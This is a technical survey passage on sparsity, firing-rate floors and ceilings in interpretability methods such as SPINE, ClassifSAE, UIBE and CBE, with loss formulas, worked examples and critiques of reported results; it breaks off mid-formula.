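To find out whether people could interpret the dimensions, Subramanian and colleagues used a test that Chang and colleagues designed in 2009 for topic models. In each question, people see the four words with the highest values on one dimension, mixed with an intruder that they try to pick out. The intruder comes from the bottom half of that dimension's ranking but is in the top 10% of at least one other dimension. If the four words share a meaning, the intruder should stand out. Random guessing would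 be right 20% of the time.

The main baseline was SPOWV (Sparse Overcomplete Word Vectors), an earlier method that also turns word embeddings into sparse, non-negative vectors, using an L1 penalty. The researchers gave it 1,000 dimensions too. They tested 300 dimensions from each of six sets of vectors, and three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, answered each question, giving 5,400 answers in total. The researchers used the majority answer, or picked one of the three at random when all disagreed.

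| Vectors | Correct, from GloVe | Correct, from word2vec | All three workers agreed (GloVe, word2vec) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.97% | 26.08% | 22%, 18% |
| SPOWV | 28.18% | 41.75% | 21%, 28% |
| SPINE | 68.35% | 74.83% | 47%, 48% |

Workers did barely better than chance on the original dimensions. SPOWV's low scores show that sparse, non-negative vectors aren't necessarily interpretable. SPINE's advantage is large, but the test doesn't show which part of SPINE produced it, because SPINE differs from SPOWV in its encoder and capped outputs as well as its penalties, and the workers never saw a version without the ceiling. The tuning was also uneven, since the researchers tuned SPINE on the automatic coherence measure, which earlier work had found to agree with human judgements, but ran SPOWV with its recommended settings, which its designers had chosen for a word-similarity task.

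The test also covers only the strongest activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted it to a sparse autoencoder on a small language model, using short passages instead of words. They drew the four matching passages from the same tenth of the unit's range of activation strengths. Judging 56 units themselves, they picked the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% in the strongest tenth. A test limited to top examples, like SPINE's, therefore probably makes units look more interpretable than they are across everything that activates them. SPINE's test also can't detect near-duplicates, since two copies of a clear dimension would both pass.

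Subramanian and colleagues then used the vectors as inputs for seven standard language tasks. The scores are percentage accuracies, except for word similarity, where the score is 100 times the rank correlation with human ratings.

| Task | GloVe | SPOWV | SPINE | word2vec | SPOWV | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 71.37 | 71.83 | 72.44 | 73.50 | 74.01 | 72.71 |
| Question type | 82.80 | 89.20 | 88.20 | 88.40 | 91.80 | 92.40 |
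| Sports news | 95.47 | 95.60 | 96.23 | 92.83 | 95.60 | 93.96 |
| Religion news | 79.35 | 81.72 | 83.40 | 83.12 | 84.79 | 82.56 |
| Computer news | 71.68 | 77.86 | 77.47 | 72.71 | 81.46 | 74.38 |
| Noun-phrase structure | 73.11 | 70.28 | 74.85 | 78.13 | 72.19 | 75.41 |
| Word similarity | 66.82 | 66.77 | 64.77 | 68.42 | 63.73 | 62.79 |

With GloVe, SPINE beat the original vectors on six of the seven tasks. With word2vec, it beat the originals on only three and SPOWV on two. The paper's claim that SPINE does significantly better on a majority of tasks is therefore too strong for word2vec. SPINE's vectors are also more than three times as long as the originals, which may help a classifier. Lengthening them further, to 2,000 or more units, made the dimensions easier to interpret but severely reduced performance on these tasks.

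### ClassifSAE: a ceiling on how many sentences activate a unit

ClassifSAE is a sparse autoencoder that limits how often its units fire, applied to the internal representations of language models that classify sentences. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, developed it after noticing that some units of an ordinary sparse autoencoder fired on a very large share of the dataset and were strongly correlated with one another. They attribute this to small datasets, which cause the autoencoder to see the same sentences many times.

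They start with a TopK autoencoder that allows ten active units per sentence. For a batch of B sentences and a maximum rate γ, each unit may be active on T = γB sentences, rounded down, at no cost. Any further activity adds to the loss:

L_sparse = Σ_j Σ_{i ∉ I_j} |z_i^j|

Here z_i^j is the activation of unit j on sentence i, and I_j is the set of T sentences that activate unit j most. Suppose a batch has ten sentences and γ is 0.2, so T = 2. A unit with activations of 5, 3, 1 and 0.5 on four sentences and 0 on the rest adds 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 to the loss. A unit active on two sentences adds nothing, and neither does a dead one. In the experiments, γ was 0.1 and the batch size was 500, so each unit could be active on 50 sentences per batch without penalty. Makhzani and Frey's method would set the excess activations to zero. Le Bail and colleagues only penalise them, because a batch may happen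 to contain many sentences on one topic.

Like SPINE's loss, ClassifSAE's sets no minimum firing rate for each unit. But because the number of active units per sentence is fixed, keeping every rate low requires many units to fire. If exactly ten units are active on every sentence, the firing rates of all units add up to 10. If no rate exceeds 0.1, at least 100 units must fire at least once. For Pythia-1B, one of the language models in the study, the autoencoder had 4,096 units, so up to 3,996 could be dead without raising this loss. ClassifSAE uses a separate loss term to reduce the number of dead units.

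The full loss is

L = λ₁·L_SAE + λ₂·L_class + λ₃·L_sparse

L_SAE is the usual TopK loss. L_class trains a small classifier to predict the language model's label from a chosen subset of the units, 20 in the main experiments. This encourages the autoencoder to put the information that matters for the decision into those units, which then serve as the concepts. The method needs no concept labels, but it isn't fully unsupervised because it uses the model's predicted classes. The weights were 0.01, 1 and 0.01.

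The evaluation covered seven language models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and four datasets: news articles on four topics (AG News), positive and negative film reviews (IMDB), offensive tweets, and the sentiment of tweets. The baselines were:

- independent component analysis (ICA), which splits activations into statistically independent components
- ConceptSHAP, which looks for concepts that suffice to recover the classifier's predictions
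- HI-Concept, which extends ConceptSHAP and rewards concepts for changing the predictions
- a plain TopK autoencoder, with the 20 units chosen afterwards.

The table averages the results over all models and datasets. "Preserved" is how often the prediction stays the same when the reconstruction from the concepts replaces the real activations. "Changed" is how often removing a concept alters the prediction on the sentences where it was active. ConceptSim is a new measure of how similar the sentences that activate a concept are to one another, based on a separate sentence-embedding model. A score of 0 means the sentences are no more alike than random ones from the same dataset, and 1 means they are one standard deviation more alike.

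| Method | Preserved | Changed | ConceptSim | Average firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 98.2% | 3.1% | 0.02 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 94.8% | 3.4% | 0.28 | 31.9% |
| HI-Concept | 99.2% | 21.0% | 0.12 | 50.5% |
| TopK autoencoder | 94.9% | 6.9% | 0.19 | 30.1% |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9% | 13.4% | 0.41 | 9.3% |

ClassifSAE's concepts were the most coherent by this measure, while HI-Concept's had the most influence on predictions. Le Bail and colleagues write that ClassifSAE had the higher ConceptSim for every pair of model and dataset, but their detailed results contain six exceptions among the 28 pairs. Three are on IMDB, where the plain autoencoder scored higher for BERT, DeBERTa and Pythia-410M.

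The ClassifSAE paper also tests the two additions separately, on Pythia-1B and AG News. The rate loss improved ConceptSim at every autoencoder size tested, and ConceptSim was highest with the rate loss alone. The classifier mainly increased the concepts' effect on predictions. This is better evidence for a ceiling than SPINE offers, because it isolates the penalty. But it covers one model and one dataset, and the rate loss could raise ConceptSim without making the concepts easier to understand. The loss makes units fire less often, and a unit for "tennis" will usually activate on sentences that are more alike than those for "sport", even if a person finds both units equally clear.

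No people judged the concepts. Paulo and Belrose tested a related score that used the same sentence-embedding model. Its correlation with human accuracy on their intrusion test was only 0.48, compared with 0.84 for a large language model judge. The units they studied respond to particular words, which a sentence embedding can easily miss, so this kind of score may work better for ClassifSAE's whole-sentence concepts.

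One example suggests how the concepts could help explain a mistake. Pythia-1B classified a report on Lithuania beating the United States at Olympic basketball as world news. Two sports concepts were active, but so was a strong world-news concept. The words that contributed most to the world-news concept were "(AFP) AFP", the name of a news agency. There was no comparable clue in HI-Concept's concepts.

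### What a single rate assumes about concepts

The Kullback-Leibler penalty with one target for all units implies that every concept should be about equally active, but the units of existing language-model autoencoders are not. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, explains that equal rates would get the most information out of each firing if all features were about equally informative. The firing rates in these autoencoders closely follow Zipf's law, the pattern by which a few words in a language are very common and most are rare. In Ayonrinde's fitted curve for GPT-2, the rate of the unit at rank i is proportional to 1/(i + 6.8), so the most active unit fires about 129 times as often as the thousandth.

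Ayonrinde compared equal and Zipf-like firing rates by fixing how many tokens (words or pieces of words) each unit could respond to. Quotas that followed Zipf's law recovered over 10% more of the language model's performance than equal quotas did. This shows that equal rates make reconstruction worse than Zipf-like rates do, but not that Zipf-like rates make the units easier to interpret.

Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, found a similar pattern when they trained sparse autoencoders on models for text search. They used the units as if they were words in BM25, a search formula that gives rare words more weight than common ones. This matched or beat the usual scoring of the two models that represent each text as a single vector. BM25 would have weighted all the units equally if each had appeared in the same number of documents, so the uneven rates probably carried useful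 information.

Some concepts are also far rarer than any target in this section. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports on autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a large language model. The largest had about 12 million working units, and its chance of including a concept passed 50% at a concept frequency slightly below one in 12 million. With ρ = 0.05, the Kullback-Leibler penalty is 0.62 for a unit with an average activity of one in 12 million, compared with 0.49 for a unit with an average of 0.5. The penalty would push the rarer unit to fire on other inputs too, as with "greenhouse" in Bau and colleagues' images.

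A ceiling makes a weaker assumption, that no single concept worth finding is more common than the limit. ClassifSAE's limit of 10% is well below the class frequencies in AG News and IMDB. Each topic makes up a quarter of AG News, so covering all of "sport" takes at least three units. Positive and negative reviews each make up half of IMDB, so covering either class takes at least five. For news this may be what a user wants, since "tennis" and "basketball" explain more than "sport" does. For film reviews, "positive" may well be the concept that the model uses, but the ceiling prevents any single unit from detecting all positive reviews. This might explain the weaker results on IMDB, but nobody has tested it by varying the limit there.

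For concept detectors in language models, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses the same 10% to define a "dense" unit and, as its title indicates, disputes that such units are merely training faults. The two figures are not directly comparable, because this paper's is a share of tokens and ClassifSAE's is a share of sentences. A word that makes up 1% of tokens can easily appear in 20% of sentences.

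Neither ceiling stops the units for rare concepts from going silent. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026), which trains autoencoders on multilingual text embeddings, reverses SPINE's loss to penalize units that fire too rarely. It squares the amount by which each unit's firing rate falls below a minimum and averages the result over all units, so units above the minimum add no penalty. Because a count of firings has no useful gradient for training, the loss approximates it with a steep sigmoid. This floor lets common concepts stay common, but if it is set too high, it distorts the detectors for rare concepts in the same way. Later methods set different targets for different groups of units, or combine a floor with a ceiling for image detectors.

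## Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction: a minimum firing share for every detector

Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction (UIBE) sets a minimum firing rate for each image detector. It relies on this minimum and its other losses to rule out sparse but useless solutions because, unlike an autoencoder, it does not reconstruct the network's activations and so has no reconstruction error to penalize them.

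In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) start from how accurate concept detectors would behave. If we applied detectors for car, plane, sky, red and white to a patch showing part of a red car, only "car" and "red" should fire. Even with hundreds of detectors, each patch would activate only a few. Working backwards, the researchers search for directions and thresholds that make few detectors fire on each patch, and expect the resulting detectors to match concepts.

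### From a direction to an output between 0 and 1

UIBE uses patches from the last convolutional layer of a trained network and leaves the network unchanged. The output of detector i on patch x is

y_i = σ((w_i·x − b_i) / M_i)

where σ is the sigmoid. The output is above 0.5 exactly when w_i·x is above the threshold b_i, which is when the detector fires. M_i controls how gradually the output rises around the threshold. A patch two units past the threshold gets an output of 0.98 if M_i is 0.5, but only 0.73 if M_i is 2.

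The experiments used as many detectors as dimensions, which is 512 for both ResNet18 and VGG16BN. The detectors' directions have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other, so the search amounts to rotating the axes of the space, starting from the raw neurons. Before applying the threshold, UIBE rescales each detector's projections to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that all detectors can share one threshold b and one M during the search.

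### Sparsity and confidence

The sparsity loss measures how evenly a patch's outputs are spread over the detectors. It divides each output by their total, q_i = y_i / Σ_j y_j, and takes the entropy, averaged over patches:

L_s = average of −Σ_i q_i log₂ q_i

The entropy is 0 bits when one detector supplies all the output and 9 bits when 512 detectors respond equally. Because of the division, the entropy stays the same if all the outputs shrink by the same factor, even to the point where no detector fires.

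The maximum-activation loss corrects this by using the outputs themselves inside the logarithm:

L_ma = average of −Σ_i q_i log₂ y_i

The table shows both losses for a single patch and four detectors. The second row is the first multiplied by 0.35.

| Outputs | Detectors that fire | Sparsity loss | Maximum-activation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 0.315, 0.035, 0.0175, 0.0175 | 0 | 0.96 | 2.33 |
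| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

For one patch, the maximum-activation loss equals the entropy minus log₂ of the total output. A larger total therefore lowers the loss, which is zero even when every detector fires. Only the sparsity loss favours a single detector over several.

Doumanoglou and colleagues give the sparsity loss a weight of 2 and the maximum-activation loss a weight of 5, because a basis can have low entropy and still be meaningless. With these weights, the loss for a patch that fully activates k detectors is 2·log₂ k, which is lowest at k = 1. This is stricter than the premise, under which a patch of red car should activate two detectors. In practice the result is a compromise. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* reports scores for an orthogonal basis of 448 directions for ResNet18, which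 the same group later retrained with a different optimisation scheme. At least one detector fired on 89% of patches (the coverage score), and an average of 2.25 detectors fired on each patch (the redundancy score).

### The floor and the margin

Neither loss so far stops one detector from taking every patch while the rest stay empty. The inactive-classifier loss therefore penalises any detector that fires too rarely:

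L_ic = average over detectors of max(0, ν − r_i) / ν

Here ν is the firing floor and r_i is the average of y_i^γ over all patches, with γ = 2.5. In the simplest version, ν = τ/I, where I is the number of detectors and τ is a share of the patches divided equally among them. With τ = 0.9, the highest value tested, and I = 512, each detector must fire on about 0.176% of patches to avoid a penalty. A detector that fires on 0.05% gets a penalty of (0.176 − 0.05)/0.176, or about 0.72, and one that never fires gets a penalty of 1.

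The exponent γ makes r_i closer to a firing rate than a plain average would be. An output of 0.9 counts as 0.77, 0.5 as 0.18 and 0.1 as 0.003. A detector with an output of 0.08 on every patch would still meet the floor without ever firing, but the sparsity and maximum-activation losses make this unlikely because they push outputs towards 0 or 1.

The rescaling also rules out complete collapse, in which one detector always fires and the others are dead. It sets every detector's average projection to 0, so a detector can fire on every patch only if the shared threshold b is negative, and can be dead only if b is positive. A milder collapse is still possible, since at the starting value of b = 0.5, one detector could fire on up to 80% of patches while others fire on none. The group's later method drops the rescaling and adds an explicit firing ceiling.

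The maximum-margin loss is

L_mm = 1/M

Without it, training could make M tiny, which would push almost every output to 0 or 1 without improving any direction. The loss favours a large M, so outputs can be confident only if patches lie far from the thresholds. The search minimises all four losses together:

2·L_s + 5·L_ma + 5·L_ic + 0.5·L_mm

Doumanoglou and colleagues chose the last two weights by intuition about how much each loss should matter.

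### What the floor means for rare concepts

Many labelled concepts fall below even a floor of 0.18%. Broden, the labelled collection that supplies the patches, has about 63,000 images. The table uses the average number of images per label that Bau and colleagues give for each category. The last column shows what share of each image carrying its label a concept would have to fill for a perfect detector to reach the floor.

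| Category | Images per label, on average | Share of all images | Share of each image to fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 59,250 | 94% | 0.2% |
| Material | 1,703 | 2.7% | 7% |
| Part | 854 | 1.4% | 13% |
| Object | 491 | 0.8% | 23% |
| Texture | 140 | 0.2% | 79% |
| Scene | 38 | 0.06% | Impossible |

A perfect detector for the average scene would fire on 0.06% of patches and incur a penalty of about 0.66. To avoid the penalty, it would have to fire on about 110 images' worth of patches, when only 38 images have the label. At least two thirds of the patches it fired on would then come from images without the label. The real problem is probably smaller, because the scene labels come from only one of Broden's source datasets and other images may show the same scenes unlabelled. Small objects and parts raise a similar problem. For example, an object that appears in 491 images and fills a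 tenth of each is also below the minimum firing share.

The floor is a penalty, not a strict rule, so a detector could stay below it if firing more often raised the other losses by more than the penalty. A detector that fires on 0.05% of patches adds 5 × 0.72/512, or about 0.007, to the total loss. If it also fires on another 0.126% of patches, each of which already activates one detector, the floor penalty disappears and the sparsity and maximum-activation losses add only 2 × 0.00126, or about 0.0025. Leaving aside the margin and the difficulty of finding such a direction, the total loss falls even if the extra patches have nothing to do with the concept.

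A high τ also affects common concepts. If every patch activates exactly one detector, the firing rates add up to 100%. With τ = 0.9, the minimum rates add up to 90%, so no detector can fire on more than about 10.2% of patches without pushing others below the minimum. Several detectors would have to share a more common concept. The limit is looser when patches activate two or three detectors each, but strong sparsity combined with a high τ comes close to requiring equal firing rates, which suits neither a common concept like "black" nor a rare one like "greenhouse".

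Doumanoglou and colleagues allow unequal floors by dividing the detectors into groups. In their test with four equal-sized groups, the floors were in the ratio 1:2:3:4 and still added up to τ. With τ = 0.7, the floors ranged from 0.05% to 0.22%. The largest floor was thus about four times the smallest, whereas the average colour label applies to over 1,500 times as many images as the average scene label.

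The later work on direction pairs uses a much lower minimum of 400 patches for ResNet18. This network usually gives 49 patches per image, so the minimum is about eight images' worth, which the average scene easily exceeds.

### Two scores for a whole basis

To evaluate a whole basis, Doumanoglou and colleagues combine its detectors' IoUs from Network Dissection into two scores.

S1 counts the detectors whose IoU is at least ξ and integrates this count over all values of ξ from 0 to 1:

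S1 = ∫₀¹ (number of detectors with IoU ≥ ξ) dξ

A detector with an IoU of 0.3 is in the count until ξ reaches 0.3, so it contributes 0.3 to the integral. S1 is therefore simply the sum of all the IoUs. S2 replaces the number of detectors with the number of different names:

S2 = ∫₀¹ (number of different names with a detector at IoU ≥ ξ) dξ

This equals the sum, over names, of the best IoU that any detector with that name achieves.

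Suppose a basis has two detectors named "sky", with IoUs of 0.5 and 0.4, one named "car" with 0.2 and one named "wheel" with 0.1. S1 is 1.2 and S2 is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8. If a third sky detector with an IoU of 0.5 replaces the wheel detector, S1 rises to 1.6 but S2 falls to 0.7. A high S1 can come from detecting one easy concept many times. S2 does not reward repetition, but it mixes variety with accuracy, since it also rises when detectors for the same concepts become more accurate.

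The integrals remove the need to choose a cut-off such as 0.04. Neither score is divided by the number of detectors, so a larger basis has an advantage.

### Removing and adjusting the floor

The main test of the minimum firing share compares bases trained with and without it. The baseline is the raw neurons with Network Dissection's usual 0.5% thresholds.

Without the minimum firing share, S1 was well below that of the raw neurons on both ResNet18 and VGG16BN. S2 was slightly above that of the raw neurons on ResNet18 and below it on VGG16BN. Doumanoglou and colleagues tried three weights for the margin loss, from 0.5 to 1.5, and the results hardly changed. Many dead or nearly dead detectors would explain the low S1, because such detectors have an IoU near 0. This evidence is indirect, though, because the comparison uses scores and not firing rates.

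With the floor, S1 was well above the baseline on both networks for every τ tested (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9). S2 improved clearly on ResNet18 but stayed close to the baseline on VGG16BN. The choice of τ mattered more on VGG16BN, where higher values gave a higher S1. S1 also rises when several detectors share an easy concept, so these higher scores do not show that a high floor is good for rare concepts.

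The number of groups made little difference. One group did slightly better on ResNet18 and four on VGG16BN. UIBE also beat the raw neurons on the older classifiers AlexNet and GoogLeNet, with τ = 0.7 and one group.

*Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers* (Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens, 2024) simplifies the minimum firing share to a single group because its settings had so little effect. It also gives exact scores for UIBE, including for a 2,048-dimensional layer of a ResNet50 that recognises actions in video frames.

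| Network | S1, raw neurons | S1, UIBE | S2, raw neurons | S2, UIBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 35.52 | 60.93 | 18.26 | 28.39 |
| VGG16BN | 34.72 | 47.58 | 11.86 | 11.69 |
| ResNet50 | 90.82 | 124.73 | 16.24 | 18.47 |

On ResNet18, UIBE's S1 is 72% higher than that of the raw neurons, and its S2 is 55% higher. Its average IoU is still low, at about 0.12 (60.93/512), compared with 0.07 for the raw neurons.

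The counts behind the ResNet18 scores help explain the improvement. Each cell gives the number of detectors with an IoU above 0.04, then the number of distinct names among them.

| Category | Raw neurons | UIBE |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 116 / 45 | 248 / 53 |
| Parts | 10 / 7 | 21 / 10 |
| Scenes | 261 / 121 | 117 / 110 |
| Materials | 2 / 2 | 8 / 6 |
| Textures | 50 / 26 | 28 / 21 |
| Colours | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
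| Total | 439 / 201 | 423 / 201 |

The total number of concept names is the same, so UIBE's higher S2 reflects more accurate detectors. UIBE found more objects and parts but fewer scenes and textures, the two categories with the fewest images per label. A minimum firing share that is too high for rare concepts would likely cause this shortfall, but other parts of the method could also cause it.

UIBE also repeats object names more often. It has 248 object detectors for 53 names, or 4.7 per name, compared with 2.6 for the raw neurons. On ResNet50, the repetition is greater, with 665 texture detectors for 39 names and 99 colour detectors for three colours. The number of action detectors fell from 336 to 140, though this network was trained to recognise actions.

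UIBE's learned thresholds may explain part of its lead. They let some detectors fire much more often than others, while the fixed 0.5% rule for raw neurons limits the IoU of a neuron that responds to a common concept such as sky. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of better directions from that of better thresholds.

None of these tests involved human judges. The losses do not use the classifier's predictions, so a UIBE detector may match a label well without showing what the classifier relies on.

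### The case for right angles

Doumanoglou and colleagues' argument for perpendicular directions depends on how the concepts are related, and they begin with independent concepts, such as "car" and "red". Suppose the two directions are 60 degrees apart and a patch lies 2 units along the car direction. Its projection onto the red direction is 2·cos 60° = 1. If the threshold for red is 0.8, the patch counts as red whatever colour the car is. If the directions are perpendicular, the projection is 0. The researchers conclude that the directions for independent concepts must be perpendicular.

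This conclusion assumes that the network represents a car along the same direction that the car detector uses. The group's later work on direction pairs drops this assumption and gives each concept one direction for writing it into the representation and another for reading it out. Suppose the network adds (1, 0) for each unit of car and (0.6, 0.8) for each unit of red. A detector with direction (0.8, −0.6) then responds only to car, because its response to red is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and one with direction (0, 1) responds only to red. These two directions are 127 degrees apart, so independent concepts do not require perpendicular detectors.

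A large number of directions cannot all be much more than 90 degrees apart, even though wider angles might suit concepts that exclude each other, such as car and tree. Finding the arrangement with the largest minimum angle is known as the Tammes problem. Three directions can be 120 degrees apart, but the largest possible minimum angle is 90.9 degrees for 64 directions and 90.1 degrees for 512, given enough dimensions. Doumanoglou and colleagues found the same pattern numerically and treat right angles as a good approximation. The approximation holds for hundreds of concepts that all exclude one another. A small group of exclusive concepts could still have wider angles among themselves while staying perpendicular to everything else.

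The argument fails for parts and wholes, as the researchers acknowledge. A patch that shows a car door also shows a car, so the car direction should be less than 90 degrees from the door direction. If "door" is (1, 0) and "wheel" is (0, 1), a natural direction for "car" is (0.71, 0.71), at 45 degrees to both. An orthogonal basis can contain door and wheel, which exclude each other, but it cannot also contain this car direction.

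Doumanoglou and colleagues checked whether interpretable directions are close to perpendicular by measuring the angles in two bases learned from labels, each with 660 directions.

| Angle between two directions | ResNet18 | VGG16BN |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 85.7° | 88.2° |
| Standard deviation | 3.8° | 2.8° |
| Closest pair | 45.5° | 57.7° |
| Widest pair | 99.5° | 100° |

They take this as support for orthogonality, but the support is weak because random directions in 512 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, with a mean angle of 90 degrees and a standard deviation of about 2.5 degrees. The learned directions are, if anything, slightly closer together than random ones. The averages also hide the closest pairs, where related concepts would show up.

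Regardless of this argument, orthogonality is useful in practice because it prevents two detectors from having the same direction. When the group later removed the constraint on ResNet18 without replacing it, S1 fell from 54.28 to 40.92 and S2 from 26.4 to 19.1, although the share of positive answers that were correct rose from 71% to 88%. The variety of concepts was greater than with the orthogonal basis only after the group added two more losses, one of them a firing ceiling. However, orthogonal detectors can still share a name, as the 248 object detectors show.

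### Comparison with detectors trained from labels

The 660-direction bases come from Interpretable Basis Decomposition, a supervised method that Zhou and colleagues published in 2018. It trains one detector for each object and part in Broden. To compare the methods on the same concepts, Doumanoglou and colleagues kept their 512 UIBE directions but renamed them using only object and part labels.

UIBE had a higher S1 than the supervised basis on both networks but a much lower S2, especially on ResNet18. The supervised method's two scores are identical because each of its detectors has a different name. On VGG16BN, even the raw neurons had a higher S1 than the supervised basis.

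Doumanoglou and colleagues attribute both results to the repeated names, because UIBE can use several directions for one concept, which leaves fewer for other concepts. The supervised basis also started with 148 more directions.

The higher S1 is not strong evidence for this explanation. A detector that covers "sky" perfectly has an IoU of 1. If four detectors each cover a different quarter of the sky instead, each has an IoU of 0.25, so S1 is still 1, while S2 falls to 0.25. Splitting a concept cleanly therefore does not increase S1, but having overlapping detectors or many detectors for easy concepts does. The supervised basis must include a detector for every concept in its list, however rare or difficult, while each UIBE detector gets whichever name fits it best.

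This advantage is smaller in a later comparison from the work on direction pairs. The unsupervised basis there has 512 directions that need not be perpendicular, and the supervised detectors cover only the 269 concepts that those directions had matched. In the table, precision is the share of a detector's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of the concept's patches that it detects. The middle row merges detectors with the same name into one that fires whenever any of them does.

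| Detectors on ResNet18 | Precision | Recall | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 0.81 | 0.20 | 50.29 | 36.99 |
| Unsupervised, merged by name | 0.73 | 0.35 | 30.77 | 30.77 |
| Supervised | 0.84 | 0.60 | 54.71 | 54.71 |

Here the supervised detectors have a higher S1 than the unsupervised ones, even though there are far fewer of them, and their average IoU is 0.2 compared with 0.1. Merging detectors with the same name raises recall from 0.20 to 0.35, which supports the idea that they find different examples of a concept, but it also lowers S2 from 36.99 to 30.77. On average, the best single detector for a concept outlines it better than all the detectors with that name combined, because the others add more wrong patches than right ones. Some detectors that share a name are probably poorly labeled and don't represent separate directions for one concept.

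Sparsity may also contribute to the low recall. When the researchers kept the unsupervised directions but used labels to reset the thresholds, average recall rose from 0.20 to 0.43, while precision fell from 0.81 to 0.60. The directions therefore carry information about many patches that the strict thresholds exclude.

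## Concept Basis Extraction and Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs: limits on both sides and a link to predictions

UIBE's search does not use the network's predictions, but two later methods from the same group do. Concept Basis Extraction (CBE), from 2024, keeps UIBE's perpendicular directions and adds one loss to link them to predictions. Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs (EDDP), from 2025, no longer requires perpendicular directions, adds an upper limit on concept activity to the existing lower limit, and learns a second direction for each concept.

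### One floor, and a network left unsure

CBE uses the same floor, ν = τ/I, for all I detectors. After a search, Doumanoglou and colleagues chose τ = 0.9 for ResNet18 and 0.95 for VGG16BN, which gives floors of about 0.18% and 0.19% of patches. On ResNet50, with 2,048 detectors and τ = 0.9, the floor is 0.04%.

The new loss depends on a hypothesis about what happens when concepts disappear. If a network recognises a park by its trees, people and benches, then removing those concepts from the internal representation should leave the network unsure what the image shows. For each patch x, the method

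1. measures how far the patch lies past each detector's threshold, d_i = w_i·x − b_i
2. moves the patch back to the boundary of every detector that fires, x′ = x − Σ_i σ(5d_i)·d_i·w_i
3. passes the altered image through the rest of the network and computes the entropy of its class probabilities.

The loss is the negative of that entropy, so training favours directions whose removal makes the class probabilities as even as possible.

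The sigmoid σ acts as a switch. Suppose a patch lies 2 units past the threshold for "car" and 3 units short of the threshold for "tree". Since σ(10) is almost 1 and σ(−15) is almost 0, the patch moves 2 units back along the car direction and stays where it is along the tree direction.

This loss needs no concept or class labels. It doesn't prove that the network relies on a concept, since the network's predictions may become less confident just because the altered representation is unlike any that a real image produces.

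### More detectors for the network's own task

CBE scored higher than UIBE on all three networks.

| Network | S1, UIBE | S1, CBE | S2, UIBE | S2, CBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 60.93 | 69.43 | 28.39 | 31.53 |
| VGG16BN | 47.58 | 48.96 | 11.69 | 12.11 |
| ResNet50 | 124.73 | 131.73 | 18.47 | 26.94 |

The improvement was small on VGG16BN and largest on ResNet50, where S2 rose by 46%. The Network Dissection counts show where the improvement came from. Each cell gives the number of detectors with an IoU above 0.04, then the number of distinct names among them.

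| Category | ResNet18, UIBE | ResNet18, CBE | ResNet50, UIBE | ResNet50, CBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 248 / 53 | 174 / 46 | 289 / 39 | 403 / 44 |
| Scenes | 117 / 110 | 258 / 135 | 332 / 42 | 104 / 52 |
| Textures | 28 / 21 | 33 / 25 | 665 / 39 | 37 / 25 |
| Colours | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 99 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| Actions | – | – | 140 / 73 | 1,082 / 120 |

With the new loss, the number of action detectors rose from 140 to 1,082 in ResNet50, the action network, and the number of scene detectors more than doubled in ResNet18, which classifies scenes. The loss seems to shift the basis towards concepts related to the network's task and away from textures and colours.

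A high floor can't be the whole explanation for UIBE's shortage of scene detectors, because CBE found 258 of them on ResNet18 with a floor as high as any tested for UIBE.

The 1,082 action detectors share 120 names, about nine detectors per name compared with about four for the raw neurons, so having more action detectors doesn't necessarily mean having more action concepts. A detector for one of the network's own classes may also explain little. If a scene classifier labels an image "kitchen" because a kitchen detector fired, a person still doesn't know what made the patch look like a kitchen.

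Doumanoglou and colleagues introduced a third score, basis impurity, which compares each detector's IoUs with an ideal of 1 for the concept it is named after and 0 for every other concept. CBE improved this score by less than 2% on each network, but the scale makes the improvement hard to interpret. With Broden's 1,197 concepts, a perfect basis would score 0, and a basis whose detectors matched nothing would score 1/√1197, or about 0.029. CBE scored 0.0256 on ResNet18.

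### Labels in the tuning

CBE minimizes a weighted sum of five losses. For ResNet18 and VGG16BN, the weights came from an automatic search, with 100 trials for the original four weights and τ, followed by further trials for the new loss. The search kept the settings with the highest S2 on held-out images from Broden's training set. S2 depends on concept labels, so labels influenced the results for these two networks even though training never used them.

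The researchers reused the ResNet18 loss weights on ResNet50 without tuning, so the rise from 18.47 to 26.94 there is the best evidence for someone who has no labels. But this is only one network, and the weights tuned on the other two networks differed a lot. The best weight for the new loss was 0.25 on ResNet18 and 0.05 on VGG16BN, and the best weight for maximum activation was 2.8 on one and 6.7 on the other. A user without labels could not have told which set suited a third network.

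It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the new loss. The CBE paper does not state whether the UIBE baseline used tuned weights or the original ones. If it used the original ones, part of CBE's lead on ResNet18 and VGG16BN may come from the tuning.

### Separate directions for reading and writing

CBE removes a concept by moving a patch backwards along the detector's own direction. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* treats this as a mistake. Its model of a patch is

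x = α_1·s_1 + … + α_I·s_I + noise + c

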